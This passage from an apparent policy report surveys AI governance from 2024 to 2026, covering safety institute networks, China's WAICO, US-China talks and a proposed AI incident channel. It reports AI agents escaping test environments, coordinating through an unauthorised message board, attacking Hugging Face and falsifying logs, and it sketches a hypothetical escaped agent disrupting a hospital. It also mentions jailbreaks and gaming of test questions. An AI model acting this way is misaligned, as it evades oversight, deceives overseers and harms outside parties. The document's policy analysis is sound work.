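Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Britain takes over the G20 presidency the same year, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would put AI at the centre of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China and the United States both belong to the G20, a group of large economies, so Britain will not have to repeat the argument about whom to invite.

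### The network of government safety institutes

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that the leaders in Seoul also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

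In the network's joint tests, several institutes put the same questions to the same model and compare their results. They first tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a document. Small differences in method changed the scores, which matters because one government can't rely on another's test until both get the same answer from the same model. A second exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin, but no Chinese institute took part. In a third, in 2025, the institutes tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

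China is outside the network partly because the network grew out of the statement on safety science that leaders issued in Seoul, at the session China did not attend. China also had no national institute to send until February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched. CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI. It is a coalition of existing organisations, such as Tsinghua University, rather than a new government laboratory. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English.

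The association is therefore a good partner for talks but a less obvious one for testing models. The British institute has its own staff to test models before release, while a body set up mostly to represent China abroad would have to rely on its member organisations for that expertise.

Two of the network's member institutes also changed in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into CAISI, which promotes American standards and looks for security weaknesses in rivals' systems. In December the network itself became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name left out "safety" and suggested a more technical aim of agreeing on how to measure what AI systems can do.

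A network focused on measurement should be easier for China to join than one focused on governance, because agreeing on how to run a test doesn't commit anyone to a policy. But at least one leading member, CAISI, now has the job of examining Chinese models for threats, and its staff would find it awkward to do that while sharing methods with Chinese colleagues.

### What membership would expose and what absence costs

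Joint safety work could help a rival or expose secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that it could also let a partner hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software the two sides build together. These risks vary widely among the network's exercises. A test of whether Llama invents facts uses a model that anyone can download and questions with no military value, so a Chinese participant would learn little that could hurt anyone. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is riskier because the questions show which steps experts consider difficult. Cyberattack tests can reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. Any participant that sees private test questions could also pass them to its country's developers, who could train their models to do well on them. American companies could cheat in the same way, but the US government would worry more about Chinese ones.

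China's absence has so far done less harm than supporters of inclusion might expect. Because the leading Chinese models are open-weight, the American and British institutes could test Kimi K3 without China's help. But outsiders can only do this after release, when it is too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading, and only while Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models. If Beijing blocks these downloads, foreign testers will lose most of their current access to Chinese models.

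Even when testers find a flaw, the developer may not fix it. Veronika Blablová writes in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. A Chinese developer may take such a result more seriously if Chinese scientists helped run the test than if it came from an American agency with a mandate to find fault.

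Partial membership would probably capture most of the benefit. China could join exercises on languages, reliability and test methods, while the current members kept biological and cyber tests to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues also identify shared protocols as one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on. The main objection is political, since even partial membership would give Beijing a seat and the respectability that comes with it, which some in Washington would see as too much.

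### Where both countries' experts sit

The scientific report that ministers discussed at Bletchley has continued as the International AI Safety Report, with a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the advisory panel for the first edition. Andrew Yao was a senior adviser. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong but makes no policy recommendations, so a government can take part without accepting any rule. Even so, the United States declined to back the second edition after backing the first.

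The UN General Assembly created two more bodies in August 2025, an expert panel and a forum for governments. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* called them the biggest effort so far to rein in AI and noted that the summits had produced only non-binding pledges. The expert panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The United States and China each have two members, the most any country is allowed. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, but the vote did not remove the American scientists.

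The panel, which has Chinese members, has already published an account of a sensitive accident at an American company. In September 2026, its brief on AI agents described the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief explained how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A similar brief about a Chinese company would be a better test of the panel's independence, given China's habit of official secrecy, which opponents of the Bletchley invitation complained about.

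The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum for governments, is open to every UN member. Its founding resolution scheduled meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The UN presented the Dialogue in September 2025, a day after Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose central control on AI. Ma Zhaoxu, China's vice foreign minister, replied that China supported a central role for the UN. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ αντιδρούν στις εκκλήσεις για παγκόσμια εποπτεία της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2025) quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, who thought the Americans had misdescribed the plan. He said the UN would offer governments a place to cooperate and leave regulation to individual states.

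American policy was also less absolute than Kratsios suggested. That same week, Trump proposed an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

Self-interest explains much of both positions. The United States has the most advanced AI companies, so global limits on frontier models would restrict it first. China can expect support at the UN from many developing countries. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, writes in the CEIAS collection that Beijing also prefers state-controlled UN processes to those that give companies and campaigners a say.

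### The Security Council session of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France, then president of the UN Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

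The heads of the two leading American AI companies asked governments to cooperate more internationally. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to assess advanced models and verify each other's promises, and set up a global system for reporting serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast incident reports and common standards for measuring what models can do. In Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asks for a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, two governments could both promise to report incidents but disagree about what counts as one.

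These proposals came from interested parties. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was the bigger danger. When his team was fighting off OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests for help, so it turned to an open model from China. His company's business depends on open models, so he too had a commercial interest, but his example counts against the view that Chinese AI is only a threat.

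Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Pakistan's foreign minister warned against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology, which Roytburg interprets as a criticism of American export controls.

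On incident reporting, the two governments were closer than their speeches suggested. Earlier that week, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had proposed the AI incident channel to China. The Trump administration was thus willing to set up an arrangement with China alone that resembled one it would not accept as part of a global system. A two-party arrangement is quicker to negotiate, and neither side has to accept an international body as referee. But it does not help Australia or any other country that an escaped agent might reach.

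China has given up very little so far by supporting global rules. While Washington blocks international governance, Beijing can praise it without revealing which limits on Chinese companies it would accept. Both governments repeated their positions at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, but China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

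### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It and 28 other countries signed the agreement to create WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy. Serbia and Belarus also signed, so Chatham House is not quite right to describe all the founders as countries of the Global South. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

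A council of members will make WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. Any state can join. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives its aim as the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. Its planned work is mostly practical: training officials and engineers, matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and encouraging joint work on open models. Xi promised to help developing countries build their abilities, and Chatham House reports plans for about 5,000 training places, offered through regional groups in which China is prominent.

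Blablová doubts that much of this is new. To her, WAICO seems to bundle what China already does with individual countries, and she notes that little is known about its funding. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Xi's message serves a commercial strategy of making Chinese open models the world's default. She thinks the strategy may succeed and still leave Chinese companies poor, because nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can download. Caster worries more about politics, and expects WAICO's members to absorb Chinese ideas about state control of information and then promote them in more influential forums.

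Any of them could turn out to be right, because WAICO has barely begun. In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, which then had 38 signatories, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). An organisation that trains civil servants and finds buyers for Chinese models could be popular without doing anything about dangerous AI. But Blablová suggests that if WAICO encouraged stricter safety tests for Chinese models, everyone who uses them would benefit.

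Washington has treated WAICO as a competitor. It already led Pax Silica, an initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals among friendly countries. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* describes a draft letter telling 35 American partners that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and rival initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft says. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Business Today's *Can’t have both* (2026) cautioned that the text might change before Washington sent it.

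China has remained open to new members joining Waico, at least in public. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. A month earlier the news site Rapporteur said that Beijing had also approached the European Commission. A Commission spokesman denied receiving any formal invitation and added that the EU had recently joined Pax Silica, according to Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ*.

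### Did exclusion push Beijing to build its own bodies?

Supporters of inclusion can plausibly argue that being excluded from other forums led China to propose WAICO. Western governments left China out of the leaders' session in Seoul in May 2024 and out of the safety institute network that November. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. When Xi opened the conference in Shanghai a year later, he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) also connects the new body to tighter American controls on chips and models.

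Li proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed, so the proposal could not have been a response to the American initiative, although IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (2026) suggests that it was. Pax Silica may have helped WAICO recruit members later. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing in July 2026.

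The idea for WAICO also predates Seoul. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi launched in October 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). When Xi launched it, China had an invitation to Bletchley and nobody had yet proposed the institute network. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, also traces WAICO to the 2023 initiative and sees it as the result of years of work on an alternative to existing rules. China had reason to seek customers for its models and votes at the UN regardless of who attended the leaders' session in Seoul.

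WAICO's tasks also suggest that Beijing did not mainly resent its absence from the testing network. If it had, it would probably have built a rival network, but it built a body for training and trade. The exclusion Chinese leaders complain about most is from advanced chips, and joining the testing network would not have changed that.

Beijing would probably have created something like WAICO anyway. But the 2023 initiative called for talks within the UN about an international AI institution, and China instead founded a separate organisation based in Shanghai. American hostility to UN governance may have encouraged that change, though Beijing would also have more influence over a body it hosts. Chip controls gave China a good argument to put to countries that fear they could be cut off next.

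CnAISDA is a better example of Western forums influencing Chinese institutions, because its founders copied a foreign model. Other countries have not always treated the forums as opposing camps. Kenya was a founding member of both the safety institute network and WAICO, and Indonesia signed both the ministers' statement in Seoul and the agreement in Shanghai. If the administration enforces the demand in Washington's draft letter, it would be harder for countries to take part in both sides' forums.

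## Government talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have also held bilateral talks on AI. These ran for about a year under Joe Biden and resumed under Donald Trump in 2026. The newer talks involve more senior people and have led to one practical plan, the AI incident channel.

### The first attempt, 2023 to 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Each government mentioned this briefly in its account of the meeting but gave no agenda or date for the talks.

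Officials met six months later, on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans stressed that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese stressed that they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks.

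The presidents achieved a little more when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and American officials had been pressing China to match it.

The nuclear statement is short and fairly clear, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI systems that watch for incoming missiles or recommend targets. A president with a few minutes to decide may depend heavily on these systems. Outsiders also can't check whether either country is complying, because nuclear command systems are secret. Neither government gave up much by making the promise, since neither is likely to want a machine to make this decision.

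Biden left office two months later. The Geneva talks had produced no working group or timetable, so the new administration had little to inherit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to the wider problem that the leadership of American agencies changes with each administration. The two governments held no official dialogue on AI in the first year and a half of Trump's second term.

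### Why the talks resumed in 2026

In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, and he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC on 14 May that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the agreement five days later, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

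They did this during several disputes. The White House had recently accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology, and Beijing had blocked the American company Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

The main new worry was cyberattacks. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep such models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. These groups could attack either country, so both governments had a reason to talk.

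It is less clear what the two governments could agree on, and neither has published a protocol. Anthropic could keep its Mythos model private, but the leading Chinese labs publish their weights, so non-state actors can download their models on the day of release. A strict protocol would therefore require much bigger changes from Chinese companies than from American ones, unless China's models were too weak for the protocol to cover.

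By September Bessent's list of topics had grown. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he wanted to discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and the possible spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which made the danger of uncontrolled agents much easier to explain to politicians.

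Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China signed up partner countries at its AI conference in Shanghai in July. The timing of the conference doesn't fit this account, because Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months earlier. American worry about Chinese competition may still have played some part.

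China had its own reasons to hold talks. Roytburg writes that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests for his visit to Washington in September. She adds that his call there to keep AI under human control, which echoed speeches at the UN a day earlier, let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi could want chips and a good reputation and also fear a model that can break into Chinese power stations.

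### New York, September 2026

Planning took most of the summer. In July, Quartz (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side and that the talks would cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the race to build them.

The meeting, held in New York on 20 September, was mainly a trade negotiation. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent attended with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic talks and mentions in one sentence that the teams also discussed AI. During the talks, Bessent proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

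China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Diplomats and security officials had held an earlier round in Geneva, but in 2026 the two governments gave the subject to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

The advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He are senior, have access to their presidents, and meet often; the September consultations were the eighth round of trade talks. But the arrangement also puts AI safety next to the subjects on which the two sides bargain hardest, so either side can easily hold up one subject to get something on another. In May, Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that leaving difficult issues such as chip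 exports to separate meetings might create a better atmosphere.

### What the two governments wrote down in Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of his White House talks with Xi, Trump wrote online that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed China felt the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Department of Justice. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

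The written results were more cooperative than Trump's post. Each government published its own list of outcomes, the American one in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passages on AI, which nearly match the Chinese ones.

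| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

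The American and Chinese sentences on the channel are so alike that officials almost certainly agreed on the wording together. The two governments' descriptions of the wider relationship had also converged. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, the American text put "respect" before those two words, as the Chinese text did.

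The disagreement over the term "super intelligence" is mostly harmless. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and he said Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and continued to use "AI".

The two names could cause trouble if a later American administration wanted to avoid reporting an accident. Many researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for a future system far more capable than any human, so the administration could claim that an ordinary model was not SI and that the channel did not cover it. A shared definition of an incident would prevent this, but neither text has one.

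### Shenzhen, November 2026

Relations became more difficult before the next summit. He Lifeng spoke to Bessent and Greer by video on 6 November and expressed "serious concern" over new American economic restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI, although the same officials had promised to hold another round of the AI dialogue that month.

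Four days later Bessent gave the fullest public description of what Washington wanted. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that people should "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, and that their interests would not always coincide.

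Exchanging good testing practices would have gone beyond the September texts, and is similar to what the network of safety institutes does without China. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the Chinese government's public summary did not list testing as a topic.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account presents this as Xi's position, not as a joint agreement. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

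The American side claimed more. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", a clear change from September, when he had wanted to leave things as they were. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. It also mentions a possible reason for the change, a growing number of technology outages in the United States that had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director.

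Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would be the broadest understanding on AI that the two countries' presidents have reached, because the 2024 statement covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks.

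Bessent also described the agreement in different ways in the same interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human.

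A rule about any military decision would cover more than a rule about major operations. For example, some ships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a human would be too slow. The first rule might forbid an AI version of such a gun, while the second would allow it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

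Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the general idea. He told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends unless governments set clear limits in advance. A person who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation may be only formally involved in the decision. Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, which makes it hard to know where to set the limits.

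The understanding may well be genuine, since Xi has often said that AI should stay under human control. But Bessent is the only detailed source for it, and the Chinese government could later deny it or describe it differently. The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower, but for now it is firmer because both governments put it in writing.

### Did the November round take place?

The two governments were supposed to hold the dialogue again by the end of November, led by He and Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. It is unclear whether they did. They had not announced a date by 17 November. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit does not mention a session, and neither Trump nor Bessent reported one in their remarks afterwards. There appears to be no public report of a separate meeting since then.

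The presidents' conversation may have counted as the round. The Korea Times suggested in September that "next exchange" referred to their meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. It is also possible that officials met without announcing it, or that the two sides missed their deadline. If a few minutes between the presidents satisfied the promise, the promise was weak, because presidents can't compare methods for testing models.

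Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Neither government has said publicly that it will take up AI there. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. AI could still come up, since the same officials prepare the talks on both trade and AI.

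### How an incident channel works

Bessent has described the incident channel only in outline. Either government should be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own AI models. For this to work, the two governments have to agree on what triggers a warning, who sends it, what it contains, what the recipient must do and what happens afterwards.

In a 1971 agreement on nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. They also agreed that the country that owned the weapon would try to make it harmless. They could send the notification over their existing hotline.

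It was easier to tell when that agreement applied than it would be with an AI channel. Nuclear accidents are rare, and a government knows where its own weapons are. Software gets into places it should not be all the time, and most such events don't matter to other governments. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche uses the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. He argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to send a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

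A hypothetical case shows how much remains unsettled. During an overnight test at an American company, an AI agent gets out of its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Guangzhou, and the hospital has to shut down its admissions system.

1. **The company finds out and tells its government.** This is less simple than it sounds. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and that they tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The September texts do not require companies to report anything.

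2. **The American government decides whether the event is serious enough.** Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, and his example is an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Guangzhou case would pass both tests. If the agent had only read some files and left, it would pass Triolo's and fail Chan's. The governments have not published a threshold.

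3. **Somebody sends the warning.** Neither government has said who would staff the channel. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but their trade teams are an odd choice for handling a cyber emergency at three in the morning. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

4. **The message has to say something useful.** The hospital's engineers would want to know how the agent got in, which accounts it is using and how to stop it. The answer to the first question might be a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and Chinese hackers could then use it against American hospitals. Chan thinks cooperation could start with technical information that leaves out sensitive details. Triolo says the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. There is no public rule on what a warning must contain.

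5. **China responds.** From inside the hospital's network, an escaped agent may look just like an American spying operation. A government could also carry out a real attack and then report it as an accident. So Chinese officials would need some reason to believe the warning, such as evidence they could check for themselves. They would also have to decide whether to keep the warning private, and whether to hold back from retaliating while the Americans tried to stop the agent. No public rule covers any of this.

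6. **The two sides follow up.** The company could explain what went wrong and show that it had fixed the problem. Neither government has said that anyone would have to do so.

The only part of this sequence described at all in public is that one government may quickly warn the other. The governments may have agreed on more in private.

The recipient's response probably matters most, because it affects whether either government will use the channel at all. A warning is also an admission, so if China answered the first one with a press conference and a demand for compensation, Washington would hesitate to send a second. Beijing would have the same worry about Washington's response. A promise to keep warnings confidential for some period would help, but a long period would leave other victims uninformed.

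The channel would also miss some incidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can warn others about an accident at one of its companies, but it may not know that a criminal in a third country has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack an American bank. Neither government is likely to report attacks by its own intelligence agencies.

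Sisson adds that both presidents should learn quickly of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI agent got into a military network, officials would have to know which of the two lines to use, and the governments have not said how the lines would work together.

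### Meetings without commitments, or the start of something durable?

Sceptics think China gains from the meetings themselves. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, as saying Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, says the United States has gained nothing strategically from the three summits of 2026.

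The results on AI fit this view fairly well. After three summits, the two governments have a dialogue with one confirmed meeting, held as part of a trade negotiation, a channel with no published rules, and an unwritten military understanding. The Asia Society paper suggests why this could continue even if both presidents are sincere. It argues that support from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step.

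But Kuo and Wang mainly discuss trade, technology controls and Taiwan, where delay can hurt the United States. Washington gives up very little by having an incident channel, and it proposed this one itself. Talks would be harmful if they led American officials to relax the chip rules or to trust Chinese promises that nobody could check. There is little sign of that so far. A new American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

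More hopeful observers don't expect much from any single meeting. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the dangers and build some confidence.

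The stronger hopeful claim is that working groups will continue after the summits end, but the evidence for this is considerably better for trade than for AI. CBS News reported that analysts valued the Washington summit because of such continuing work. The groups that started work there were the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment, which deal with tariffs and business. The two governments have named no technical group for AI, and the only people publicly identified with the AI dialogue are the trade negotiators.

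Events in November also give the hopeful side some support. China complained about American restrictions on 6 November, yet Xi still called for coordination on AI safety two weeks later. Bill Drexel, who had argued before Bletchley that China subordinates shared problems to its wider rivalry with the United States, would probably have expected Beijing to drop AI from the agenda when Washington tightened the chip rules. In September, Guo had also said that China was willing to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But these are only statements, and without a report of a November round, it remains possible that one side let the talks slip.

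The hopeful reading could soon look much stronger if the governments name an office in each capital to run the channel and send a test message. The trade truce will be another test. In September the two sides extended it by two months beyond 10 November, so it will run out in early January unless they renew it. If it lapses, Bessent and He would have to keep the AI dialogue going during a new tariff dispute.

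## Expert dialogues and the safety research that rivals can share

Chinese and Western scientists began meeting to discuss extreme risks from AI in October 2023, seven months before the two governments held their first dedicated talks. The scientists' statements are far more specific than anything the US and Chinese governments have agreed to, but it is hard to show that either has acted on them. Some of the scientists also want the two countries to do safety research together, which raises the question of what a rival could learn from the work.

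### How unofficial dialogue is meant to work

Diplomats follow instructions and often can't judge technical claims. In Track 2 dialogues, experts from both countries write down the dangers they agree on and then brief officials. A Chinese official might distrust an American diplomat who warns that AI could escape human control, but take the same warning seriously from Andrew Yao. Each government also learns that the other side's experts share its worries, which makes formal talks less risky to propose.

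The second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in March 2024, followed this plan closely. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) says the hosts were the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, and the Beijing Academy of AI. The scientists spent the first day discussing risks and possible regulation, and wrote a joint statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers' own account, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement.

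Yao started the series with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The series had included five meetings by June 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Signatories included | Main demands |
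|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin | A third of AI research budgets for safety; "red lines", with rapid shutdown of any system that crosses them |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | The four founders; Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner; Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu AI | A ban on systems that copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their creators, or help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
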